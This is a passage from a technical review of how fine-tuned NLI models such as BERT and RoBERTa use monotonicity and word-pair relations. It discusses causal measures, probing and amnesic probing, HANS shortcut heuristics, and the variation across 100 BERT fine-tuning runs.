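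These four models differ more on ANLI-R1, where their scores range from 59.6% to 83.7%. The two trained on ANLI also have better word-pair values, with a gap between TCE and DCE of about 0.39, compared with 0.27 for the other two. The extra training may have improved how the models use word pairs, but it did almost nothing for their use of context, which is weak in all four despite their high MNLI accuracy.

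Lower down the table, models with similar accuracy seem to behave differently. BERT scores 76.6% on SNLI and BART with HELP scores 72.7%, but their word-pair TCEs are 0.350 and 0.766. On ANLI-R1, BERT scores 56.7% and RoBERTa with HELP scores 56.5%, but their gaps between context TCE and DCE are 0.056 and 0.665.

All these comparisons involve BERT, whose scores are suspiciously low. The six models other than the two BERT models fall into two groups, one with high benchmark accuracy and little sensitivity to context and one with lower accuracy and high sensitivity. Among these six, no two models with similar accuracy on SNLI or MNLI differ clearly in their sensitivity to context.

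### Why BERT's scores look wrong

A model that always answered "non-entailment" would score higher on MNLI than either BERT or BERT with HELP. According to Williams and colleagues, the most common label makes up 36.5% of the matched test set and 35.6% of the mismatched one. Entailment can't be more common than that, so always answering "non-entailment" would score at least 63.5% on the matched set and 64.4% on the mismatched set. BERT scored 62.0% and 62.3%, and BERT with HELP scored 62.7% and 62.6%.

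The MNLI test labels are not public, so Rozanova and colleagues probably used the development sets. The proportions may be slightly different there, but that would not change the overall result. RoBERTa with HELP is also close to the baseline, with 66.8% on matched MNLI and 65.6% on mismatched.

Nie and colleagues balanced ANLI's test labels, so always answering "non-entailment" would score 66.7%. Six of the eight models score below that on the first round. Their low scores are less surprising because ANLI is deliberately difficult and none of the six had trained on it.

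The BERT model in the causal study scored 76.6% on SNLI, which is much stranger because it was trained on SNLI. Hugging Face's *bert base snli*, a publicly shared model of the same size, scores 90.88% on the SNLI test set with three classes. Its two-class accuracy must be at least as high, because merging two labels can only turn wrong answers into right ones.

One possible explanation is an error in reading the model's labels, a risk that Rozanova and colleagues warned about in 2023. Their model has the same name as *bert-base-uncased-snli*, a widely downloaded Hugging Face model whose page gives no documentation. If they used that model, they would have had to work out which output stood for which label. A related BERT model, which the group behind *bert-base-uncased-snli* trained on MNLI, had this problem. The Hugging Face page for *textattack bert base MNLI fixed* lists 7% accuracy on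 mismatched MNLI before the label order was corrected and 84.44% afterwards.

However, simply mixing up the labels would not give a score of 76.6%. Suppose a model labels 91% of SNLI pairs correctly, and the three labels are equally common:

- If a researcher confuses only neutral with contradiction, the two-class score does not change, because both count as non-entailment. It stays at 91% or above.
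- If a researcher reads contradiction as entailment, almost all the true entailments and contradictions count as wrong. Only the neutral pairs and some of the model's original errors can count as right, so the score is at most about 43%.
- If a researcher reads neutral as entailment, the same limit applies.

A partial error could still explain the score. For example, if the code ignored the neutral output and compared only the other two, BERT would still get most entailments and contradictions right but would call many neutral pairs entailments. That could produce a score in the seventies. Alternatively, the model may have been poorly trained. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

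Two other results suggest that something went wrong with BERT in particular. Fine-tuning on HELP raised its accuracy on held-out HELP pairs from 63.6% to only 66.8%, whereas RoBERTa reached 97.6%. Yet in other studies BERT learned a great deal from HELP. BERT's word-pair TCE and DCE are also almost equal, which suggests that its predictions did not depend on which word was broader. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues' SNLI-trained BERT did very well on MoNLI's pairs without negation. The correct labels for those pairs depend on which word is broader, and the pairs supplied most of NLI-XY's word pairs.

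If the researchers misread the labels, the error would affect BERT's causal results as well as its accuracy. They might have counted a switch between neutral and contradiction as a change to or from entailment, when it should count as no change. It is safer not to base conclusions on either BERT model.

### Whether HELP has to cost accuracy

RoBERTa and BART improved greatly after training on HELP, and the amount of data does not explain why. The RoBERTa model trained on four datasets had more than 1.1 million training pairs, not counting FEVER-NLI, but its context TCE and DCE are equal. After further training on about half of HELP's 36,000 pairs, the MNLI-trained RoBERTa had a gap of 0.665 between the two measures.

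Some of this gain may come from training on HELP's style of sentence. But RoBERTa also improved from 46.1% to 78.2% on MED, a dataset written mostly by people. Yanaka and colleagues report that HELP and MED share only 15.2% of their vocabulary.

The word-pair results also improved, which surprised Rozanova and colleagues because they had thought HELP improved only the handling of context. RoBERTa's word-pair TCE rose from 0.613 to 0.754. Better handling of contexts could partly explain this rise, because a model has to reverse a word-pair relation to use it correctly in a downward context. But the DCE fell from 0.343 to 0.276, so RoBERTa also became somewhat less dependent on the particular words.

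These gains came with large losses on the benchmarks. RoBERTa lost 27.3 points on MNLI and 19.3 on SNLI, while BART lost 13.8 on MNLI and 20.8 on SNLI. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that any training that discourages shortcuts might lower benchmark scores, since shortcuts often give the right answer.

The loss of shortcuts probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy. BART's MNLI accuracy fell about half as much as RoBERTa's, but its sensitivity to context rose nearly as much. Both models became slightly less robust to the wording of contexts, with DCEs rising from 0.107 to 0.163 for RoBERTa and from 0.136 to 0.189 for BART. This is hard to explain if the models had only stopped using shortcuts.

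A simpler explanation is that the models forgot some of what they had learned from MNLI. They were last trained on pairs of nearly identical sentences, and none of those pairs was a contradiction. The two sentences in a benchmark pair usually differ much more, and about a third of benchmark pairs are contradictions.

Training on MNLI and HELP together largely avoids the problem. *HELP* compares models trained on MNLI alone with those trained on both datasets. It measures monotonicity reasoning with problems from the GLUE diagnostic set, using a correlation score on which 100 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance and −100 means every answer is reversed.

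| BERT trained on | MNLI matched (%) | MNLI mismatched (%) | Upward problems | Downward problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.6 | 83.4 | 50.4 | −67.5 |
| MNLI and HELP | 84.4 | 83.1 | 67.0 | 29.8 |
| MNLI and 500,000 pairs with several quantifiers | 78.4 | 78.6 | 59.6 | −49.3 |

The kind of training examples added mattered more than the number. Adding HELP lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 points and ESIM's by 0.2 and 0.6 points. Adding a much larger set of artificial sentences with several quantifiers, such as "Every dwarf licks no rifle", reduced BERT's accuracy by about 5 to 6 points and improved its performance on downward problems far less than HELP did.

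The test has only 30 upward and 30 downward problems, but BERT's large gain on MED's downward pairs after the same training is consistent with its results. Yanaka and colleagues suggest that MNLI acts as a "buffer" that limits the side effects of training on monotonicity examples.

BERT also kept its SNLI accuracy when it learned from MoNLI to handle "not". So at least BERT can become sensitive to monotonicity without losing much benchmark accuracy. The large losses in the causal study probably resulted mainly from how the researchers trained those models.

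Training on both MNLI and HELP made BERT worse at sentences in which two downward operators cancel out. These studies did not include a causal test of a model trained on both datasets, so we don't know whether such a model would be as sensitive to context as RoBERTa with HELP.

Even so, the two BERT models support Rozanova and colleagues' claim about accuracy better than the researchers' own eight models do. The two BERT models have almost identical MNLI scores, yet one gave the opposite of the correct answer on most downward-monotone problems, while the other did better than chance on them.

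### Predictions that change when the wording does

Replacing a context or a word pair can produce an odd sentence, so a model that changes its prediction may seem more fragile than it is. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) tested robustness with a gentler change, rewording hypotheses without changing their meaning, for example from "Sweat built up upon his face" to "The sweat had built up on his face".

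The researchers tested six models trained on MNLI, including BART-large and RoBERTa-large, using only pairs that each model had labelled correctly. A language model, Flan-T5-XL, reworded each hypothesis. The researchers kept a rewording only if the NLI model under test predicted that it and the original hypothesis entailed each other. They collected five rewordings per hypothesis and recorded whether any of them changed the model's prediction when paired with the original premise.

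This design detects inconsistent predictions. The model has already treated the two hypotheses as equivalent, so it should give both the same label. Two people checked a sample of 100 rewordings and marked 99% as having the same meaning as the original.

| | Accuracy on MNLI (%) | Pairs with a changed prediction, MNLI (%) | Accuracy on SNLI (%) | Pairs with a changed prediction, SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
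| RoBERTa-large | 90.56 | 11.56 | 86.44 | 14.98 |
| BART-large | 90.10 | 12.35 | 87.55 | 15.52 |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.32 | 11.54 | 88.87 | 13.39 |
| DeBERTa-base | 88.77 | 13.81 | 84.39 | 17.01 |
| DistilBART | 87.17 | 16.80 | 84.37 | 23.68 |

On MNLI, at least one of five rewordings changed RoBERTa's prediction for 11.56% of the pairs it had labelled correctly. The average rate for a single rewording is therefore between 2.3% (if only one rewording changed each affected prediction) and 11.56% (if all five did). RoBERTa's DCEs were 0.107 for contexts and 0.343 for word pairs, but the causal test makes one replacement at a time and includes examples that the model gets wrong, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that ordinary rewording affects the model's predictions much less than new words do.

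The models were less consistent on unfamiliar data. On the first round of ANLI, rewording changed the prediction for 35.01% of RoBERTa's correctly labelled pairs and 42.89% of BART's. Arakelyan and colleagues suggest that many of the original correct answers in such cases were inconsistent guesses. This is plausible because RoBERTa labelled only 46.4% of the pairs correctly and BART 46.2%.

They also say that more than half of the changed labels switched to the opposite label, but their counting method overstates this. Neutral has no opposite, so they counted every change from neutral as a switch. On average, at least one rewording changed the label for 13.41% of MNLI entailments, but at least one changed it to contradiction for only 2.78%. For MNLI contradictions, 11.17% changed label and 3.69% changed to entailment. Most of these changes were therefore to neutral, which is a less serious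 inconsistency.

On SNLI, the accuracies of DeBERTa-base and DistilBART (a smaller model trained to imitate BART) differ by only 0.02 points, but rewording changed the prediction for 23.68% of DistilBART's correctly labelled pairs and 17.01% of DeBERTa-base's. With about 8,400 pairs per model, this gap of 6.7 points is about ten times its standard error. Part of the gap could come from the choice of rewordings, because each model was tested only on those it had accepted, and these may have differed between the two.

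## Whether models represent monotonicity internally

After training on MNLI, RoBERTa rarely changed its prediction when a new context changed the correct label. Either the model did not represent the new context's opposite monotonicity, or it represented it but did not use it to make the prediction. Replacing words in the input cannot distinguish these two cases, so researchers have also examined the model's internal vectors, mostly with probes.

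### Probes and control tasks

To build a probe for monotonicity, a researcher runs sentences through the trained model, saves a vector from each run and labels it "upward" or "downward". A small classifier, the probe, then learns to predict the label from the vector while the model stays fixed. If the probe also labels new vectors correctly, the vectors must contain information that correlates with monotonicity. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label from the total.

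The probe is also trained, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe learned more than what the model represents. A vector that only identified the words of a sentence would contain all the information needed to work out monotonicity, and a strong enough probe could learn to work it out from that vector.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. No linguistic knowledge helps with such a task, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task is its selectivity. They tried three kinds of probe for parts of speech on vectors from ELMo, an early language model. The two simplest scored as follows:

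| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The stronger probe scored 97.3% on the real task, compared with 97.2% for the linear probe, but it could also memorize most of an arbitrary list, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats control tasks as a standard baseline, but accuracy on them depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. A high control score can therefore also mean that the vectors make words easy to tell apart.

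### Weak monotonicity and strong word relations

Rozanova and colleagues built NLI-XY for a probing study that first appeared as *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences in Neural NLI* (2021). They trained one set of probes to predict the context's monotonicity and another to predict the word-pair relation, both from the vectors for the inserted words. The word "fruit" is the same in "I ate fruit" and "I did not eat fruit", so a monotonicity probe can succeed here only if the model's layers have carried information from the context into the vector for "fruit".

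The researchers used linear probes with two controls. One was a control task with random labels. The other was the nuclear norm of a probe's weight matrix (the sum of its singular values), which measures the probe's complexity. Comparing probes of similar complexity keeps one model from looking better just because its probe was more powerful.

For the RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, the probes predicted monotonicity with 59% accuracy and the word-pair relation with 84%. Always guessing the most common class in the NLI-XY test set would score about 51% and 40%, respectively. The probes could therefore easily recover the relation but could barely recover monotonicity, as one would expect if the model relied on the word pair and ignored the context. Rozanova and colleagues found weak monotonicity information across popular NLI models with high benchmark scores. The word-pair relation was harder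 to recover from BERT-base, where the probe reached only 51%.

Even a probe score of 84% does not prove that RoBERTa stores the relation itself. A probe that sees the vectors for both words could learn roughly how general each word is and compare the two. The later interchange interventions on BERT suggest this may be happening, because the part of the vector that seemed to hold the relation split into one part for each noun.

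Fine-tuning on HELP raised the probe score for monotonicity from 59% to 84% and lowered the score for the relation from 84% to 76%. The rise in the monotonicity score is consistent with the causal test, in which RoBERTa became far more sensitive to context after the same training.

Models can learn monotonicity without any training on inference. In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) trained small language models on Wikipedia text and probed them on pairs of sentences, such as one with "rarely" and one with "sometimes". A linear probe distinguished upward from downward contexts with 97% accuracy across nine kinds of construction. The NPIs in the title are negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that English mostly allows only in downward contexts.

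A probe could get such a score by recognizing "rarely", "no" and "not" separately. Jumelet and colleagues therefore also trained probes on eight of nine kinds of construction and tested them on the kind left out. Accuracy stayed above 90% for five of the kinds, including negation and "only", but fell to 78% for quantifiers and 66% for superlatives. The models seem to have partly grouped downward contexts together, while also encoding information about particular constructions.

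The researchers also ranked all 50,000 words in the vocabulary by how closely the weights for predicting each word matched the weights of the monotonicity probe. Eleven negative polarity items had a median rank of 9, so the models predicted "any" and "ever" from much the same information that the probe used. The researchers left open whether the models had also learned which inferences are valid in these contexts.

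### Information that is present but unused

Another set of RoBERTa probes, by Rozanova and colleagues in 2023, gave different results about what MNLI training left out. They probed the last layer's vector for the start-of-input marker, which the classifier uses to choose a label.

| Probe accuracy (%) | Monotonicity, inserted words | Monotonicity, final vector | Relation, inserted words | Relation, final vector |
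|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 59 | 75 | 84 | 80 |
| RoBERTa with HELP | 84 | 88 | 76 | 81 |

They describe the features as about equally detectable in both places. But for RoBERTa before training on HELP, monotonicity was much easier to detect in the final vector (75% against 59%), so the finding that monotonicity is weak in this model depends on where it is measured.

The 75% result also makes RoBERTa's behaviour more puzzling. The vector that determines its answer contained information correlated with monotonicity, yet RoBERTa changed its prediction no more often when the monotonicity of the context changed than when it stayed the same. The probe may have detected "not" or "no", which often appear in downward contexts, but RoBERTa's predictions did not follow that cue either.

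A probe can detect a feature that has no effect on a classifier's output. Suppose the classifier computes a score *w* · *x* from a vector *x*, and the feature shifts *x* along a direction *v*. If *w* · *v* = 0, the shift leaves the score unchanged. A probe trained on the same vectors learns separate weights, which can align with *v* and recover the feature perfectly.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used NLI to test whether models keep information they don't need. They trained models only on MNLI pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. A probe still read tense from one model's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of model trained on an equal number of ordinary MNLI pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

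Much of that information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on general text. With random initial vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Both are still above chance, but an artificial task showed that a model's vectors can encode even random noise. In that task, the label depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could still tell which strings contained it, though less accurately when the model's vectors were small.

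RoBERTa's case may be similar. Its earlier training on general text rewarded distinguishing contexts that allow "any" from those that don't, but the distinction changed the label in few of the MNLI examples it was then trained on.

The same gap appears in newer and larger models. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that probes for broader and narrower words were least accurate on Pythia, more accurate on GPT-2 and most accurate on Llama 3.1. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether the directions that encode such relations also control which word a model predicts. Accuracy in reading the relations ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9 across four models. The relations were often reasonably easy to read in Qwen3 14B, but the directions only weakly influenced its predictions.

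### Removing a feature from the final vector

Rozanova and colleagues wanted to know which of the readable features RoBERTa's classifier uses. They applied amnesic probing, a method from earlier work by Elazar and colleagues, which deletes a feature and checks whether the model gets worse at its task:

1. Train a linear probe to read the feature from the final vectors.
2. Find the directions that the probe relies on, and set the vectors to zero along them.
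3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and remove its directions as well.
4. Stop when new probes do no better than always giving the commonest answer.
5. Pass the altered vectors to the model's own classifier and measure its accuracy.

If *R*ᵢ is the projection onto the directions found in round *i*, the altered vector is *x′* = (*I* − (*R*₀ + … + *R*ₙ))*x*. The procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

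*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why removing a probe's direction once is not enough to erase a feature. Suppose a vector stores a feature *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can read the feature just as well. In every case Jiang tested, a new probe matched the original probe's accuracy after the removal of a single direction.

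NLI-XY suits this method because its labels depend on only two features. Without information about one of them, a model could score above about 60% only by luck. RoBERTa with HELP scored about 80%, so successfully removing either feature should have lowered its score by about 20 points.

| Model | Information removed | Probe accuracy, before / after (%) | NLI-XY accuracy, before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
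| RoBERTa with HELP | Word-pair relation | 80.6 / 40.2 | 79.8 / 79.9 |
| RoBERTa with HELP | Monotonicity | 87.7 / 41.4 | 79.8 / 79.7 |
| RoBERTa with HELP | Both features | 64.5 / 20.5 | 79.8 / 80.1 |
| RoBERTa with HELP | Correct label | 78.1 / 40.6 | 79.8 / 78.2 |
| RoBERTa, two further rounds of fine-tuning | Correct label | 82.8 / 57.9 | 80.2 / 63.7 |
| RoBERTa | Word-pair relation | 80.4 / 34.8 | 57.2 / 66.2 |
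| BERT with HELP | Both features | 37.2 / 20.1 | 45.8 / 59.4 |

In the first four rows, the probes could no longer detect the feature after its removal, but the classifier's accuracy barely changed. Rozanova and colleagues conclude that a feature should not be called unused just because removing it doesn't lower accuracy. Otherwise, RoBERTa with HELP would not be using monotonicity, the word-pair relation or even the correct label, which is absurd for a model that gets 80% of the labels right.

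The researchers suspect that INLP removed too little. Features with two or three classes take up few directions, and RoBERTa-large's vectors have 1,024 components that may repeat the same information. The usual control, removing small numbers of random directions, could not reveal the problem because it had no effect either.

They set aside the possibility that the vectors also store the features in a nonlinear form, arguing that the final classification layer is linear and could not use it. This is hard to reconcile with the fourth row. A linear classifier is in effect a linear probe, yet this one still got 78.2% of the labels right when newly trained probes got 40.6%. Either the new probes missed linear information, or the classifier is more than a linear layer. RoBERTa's usual classifier includes a nonlinear step before its output layer, so the second explanation is plausible.

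The removal did sometimes have an effect, as the last three rows show. The RoBERTa with two further rounds of fine-tuning lost 16.5 points when INLP removed the correct label, which is the effect the method should have. BERT with HELP gained 13.7 points and ended with almost exactly the accuracy of a model that always answers "non-entailment". Its predictions must have changed a great deal, but its accuracy had started so low that the change looks like an improvement. Counting changed predictions, as the causal test does, would have been more informative here than measuring accuracy.

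### Keeping only the feature, and better ways to remove it

Rozanova and colleagues then reversed the operation. Their "mnestic" probing keeps only the directions the probes found and sets everything else to zero, so the classifier receives (*R*₀ + … + *R*ₙ)*x*. Accuracy climbed steeply as they kept more directions chosen for the correct label or for the combination of both features, and nearly as steeply with directions chosen for the word-pair relation. Directions chosen for monotonicity did not raise accuracy dramatically faster than other directions from the original vector, so the researchers did not conclude that the classifier depends on the monotonicity directions.

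This is more informative than the removal experiment, but it needs many random comparisons because performance with random directions varied unpredictably. As few as three random directions sometimes matched the full vector. The directions found by a probe may also carry other information correlated with the feature.

INLP can also fail by removing too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, used it to remove grammatical relations, a feature with 41 classes, from BERT. This took 779 projections and cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%. The same number of random projections cut it to 4.7%, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of grammatical information. Mean projection, which removes one direction per class based on the class averages, lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while removing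 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. That difference can reasonably be attributed to the missing grammatical information.

INLP can give clear results with enough directions and a matched comparison. Jiang allowed up to 256 directions in pretrained models fine-tuned on tasks such as counting open brackets. Removing the relevant directions reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89% in two of the models, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. The small number of classes therefore can't alone explain why RoBERTa's accuracy didn't change.

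Changing a feature may work better than deleting it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared methods that erase a subject's grammatical number from BERT's vectors with methods that switch it between singular and plural. They used separately trained probes to check whether each method changed the intended feature and left another one unchanged. The switching methods were more reliable at every layer, although no method was reliable across all layers. Interchange interventions also substitute one value for another, which is a reason to give their results more weight than the removal results.

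### Word relations after HELP

The probing and causal results seem to conflict on one point. After fine-tuning on HELP, the probes' score for reading the relation from RoBERTa's vectors for the inserted words fell from 84% to 76%. Rozanova and colleagues had therefore credited HELP only with better handling of context. Yet in the causal test, the fine-tuned RoBERTa responded more often to word-pair changes that mattered and less often to those that didn't.

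The choice of which vectors to probe partly explains this. In the final vector, which the classifier uses, probes could recover the relation as well after training on HELP as before (80.6% against 80.4%). The information therefore still reached the classifier, despite any loss in the vectors for the inserted words.

That explains why behaviour did not get worse, but not why it improved. The most likely reason is that the classifier made better use of information already available to it. HELP made RoBERTa's answers depend less on the particular words in a pair, which can happen without the relation becoming easier to decode.

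RoBERTa may also have begun to combine the relation with monotonicity before the final layer, keeping the result but losing some information about the relation and monotonicity themselves. Two other probe scores from the final vector fit this idea. After training on HELP, the score for the correct label rose from 73.6% to 78.1%, while the score for the exact combination of monotonicity and relation fell from 72.4% to 64.5%. These are modest differences between two models, so they are only a hint.

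Better handling of downward contexts probably accounts for some of the improvement too. Reporting the word-pair results separately for upward and downward contexts would show how much. Upward contexts need no reversal, so an improvement there would have to come from better use of the relation itself.

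## One hundred copies of BERT with the same MNLI accuracy

The eight models in the causal test differ in architecture and training data, so either could explain why some respond to context and others do not. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, kept both the same. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, and the resulting models had MNLI accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. On one simple kind of sentence pair, their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

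Those pairs test word order, not monotonicity or negation. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", and a model can recognize this only by keeping track of who visited whom. The experiment therefore shows how much equally accurate models can differ on a feature that rarely matters in MNLI, but it doesn't show whether they differ in how they handle "not" or "every".

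### Three shortcuts based on shared words

The pairs come from HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained on MNLI predict entailment when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, and described three versions of this shortcut. The last two columns show how many MNLI training pairs fit each version and how many conflict with it.

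| Shortcut | Predict entailment if the hypothesis is... | Example where this is wrong | Fit | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor / The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | an unbroken string of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced / The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran / The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

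Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it, so each row's counts include those in the rows below. About eight pairs fit the lexical overlap rule for every one that conflicts with it. The conflicting pairs are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise only, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the overlap rule and still get those 133 pairs right by treating a negation in only one sentence as a sign of contradiction.

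HANS has 30 sentence templates, each used to make 1,000 pairs. For every shortcut, five templates produce entailments, which the shortcut labels correctly, and five produce non-entailments, which it labels incorrectly. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model can't reject a pair because it describes something absurd, such as a book reading a student. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of the pairs. Crowd workers averaged 76% and were about equally accurate on entailments and non-entailments.

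McCoy and colleagues first tested four models, including one BERT, and all four nearly always predicted entailment. BERT had scored 84% on MNLI but got every subject-object swap wrong, as in the doctor-and-lawyer example. This result came from a single training run, so it doesn't establish that BERT trained on MNLI always fails on swaps.

### The same training, 100 times

The researchers started all 100 runs from the same pretrained BERT and used the same MNLI training pairs and settings. Only the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training pairs varied, both at random, so any difference between the models must come from randomness in training.

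On MNLI, the models had similar scores and mostly gave the same individual answers. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 development pairs. All 100 models were right on 6,526 pairs and wrong on 526.

They differed most on HANS pairs where the lexical overlap rule gives the wrong answer:

| Kind of pair | Example (all non-entailment) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation |
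|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctor | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists / The artists saw the manager | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised / The author saw the judge | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge / The athlete saw the judge | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
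| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor / The student stopped the doctor | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Guessing would give 50%, so even the best run was not good at swaps. The runs also don't divide neatly into models that use word order and models that ignore it. On passives, all of them accepted at least 99% of the valid inferences and at least 96% of the invalid ones, so none reliably distinguished who did the action from who it was done to.

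A general tendency to predict non-entailment, which would also raise a model's score on these pairs, explains little of the range, because every run still correctly labeled at least 93% of the valid inferences with full word overlap.

As with monotonicity, too few MNLI pairs depend on the feature for accuracy to show the difference. The 261 pairs that conflict with the overlap rule are 0.07% of the training data. If they are equally common in the development set, getting them all right instead of all wrong would raise a model's score by less than 0.1 percentage points.

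A single HANS result describes only one trained model, so it would take many runs to establish what BERT usually learns from MNLI. The BERT in the earlier study scored 0% on swaps, but another run of nearly the same procedure could have scored 60%.

### Several rules that fit the same data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) offers a general explanation. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to having more unknowns than equations. For example, *x* + *y* = 10 has the solutions (5, 5) and (9, 1), and nothing in the equation favours either. Similarly, a rule that uses word order and a rule that only counts shared words both fit nearly all of MNLI. The MNLI test pairs can't distinguish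 the two rules because they come from the same source as the training pairs.

A model can also fail because a shortcut is the most accurate rule for its training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information about the doctor's judgement that the rest of the image might not contain, so a model that ignored them would have been less accurate on that data. When this happens, retraining should produce the same fault each time. If the fault appears in some runs but not others, underspecification is the better explanation.

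By this standard, underspecification seems to explain BERT's errors on swaps but not on passives. However, other evidence suggests that neither error improves accuracy on MNLI. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% without the added pairs. Using word order correctly therefore didn't lower its MNLI accuracy.

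Underspecification explains why runs can differ, but not why most of them ended up close to the shortcut. Since the average score on swaps was 19%, something in BERT or in the training procedure probably makes the overlap rule easier to learn, with chance determining how far each run departs from it. McCoy and colleagues suggest instead that training has many "equally attractive" end points and that a run reaches one of them by chance.

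D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT-large, pretraining it five times and fine-tuning each version on MNLI 20 times, which again gave 100 models. Accuracy on matched MNLI ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%, while results on HANS and most of their other challenge sets varied much more. One of these sets adds an irrelevant negation to ordinary MNLI pairs, so it bears more directly on negation than the swaps do. However, it tests whether an irrelevant "not" leads a model to the wrong label, and a model could pass that test and still mishandle a "not" that reverses an inference.

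The researchers compared how the 100 models ranked on each test, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with matched MNLI accuracy was 0.07 for HANS and 0.17 for the matched version of the negation test. The correlation between HANS and the negation test was only 0.1, so a run that did well on word order was hardly more likely than others to ignore the irrelevant negation. Pretraining also affected the results, especially on the negation test, where models from different pretraining runs differed systematically.

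These low correlations apply only to models whose MNLI scores are within a point of each other. Models that score 90% on MNLI may still tend to do better on HANS than models that score 70%.

### Whether noise could explain the range

A test set is only a sample, so some of the variation in scores between runs is noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, measured how much by training an image classifier 60,000 times. The runs' test scores had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, but Jordan estimated that their accuracy on unlimited new images of the same kind would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Runs that did unusually well on one half of the test set did almost no better than average on the other half.

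Jordan found that fully trained models make nearly independent errors, meaning that an error on one image barely changes the chance of an error on another. If the test has *n* items and a share *ε*ᵢ of runs get item *i* wrong, independent errors give the scores a variance of

(1 / *n*²) × Σ *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ).

This formula makes it possible to estimate the noise in the 100 BERT runs:

- **MNLI.** Two runs gave different labels to 6.9% of the pairs on average, so one was right and the other wrong on at most that share. For a single item, the chance of this happening is 2*ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ), so the average of *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ) is at most 0.0345. The standard deviation from noise is then at most √(0.0345 / 9,815), or 0.19 points. A hundred scores usually span about five standard deviations, which here is 0.9 points. The actual range was 1.2 points.
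- **Swaps.** With an average accuracy of 19% on 1,000 pairs, noise gives a standard deviation of at most √(0.19 × 0.81 / 1,000), or 1.2 points, and a range of about 6 points. The actual standard deviation was 17 points and the range was 66.

Noise could therefore explain most of the variation on MNLI but very little of the variation on swaps. If the small differences in MNLI scores are mostly noise, they can't predict much, which helps explain the low correlations with MNLI accuracy.

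The 1,000 swaps all follow one template, so a model's errors on them are unlikely to be independent. A model that accepts one swap will probably accept others. This consistency is part of what the researchers wanted to measure, but it limits what the results show about ordinary text, where sentences are more varied.

Jordan's results support this reading. When the test images differed in kind from the training images, the runs differed more than noise could explain. The standard deviation after removing noise was 0.257 points on a set of sketches, compared with 0.034 on ordinary photographs. HANS differs from MNLI in a similar way, although the spread on swaps is far larger than any Jordan found with images.

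### Straight lines between trained models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for a sign of these differences in the weights of the same 100 models. A trained model is a long list of numbers, so two copies of BERT can be mixed by averaging each number with its counterpart. If *θ*_A and *θ*_B are the two lists, the mixtures are

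*θ*_α = *α* × *θ*_A + (1 − *α*) × *θ*_B, for *α* between 0 and 1.

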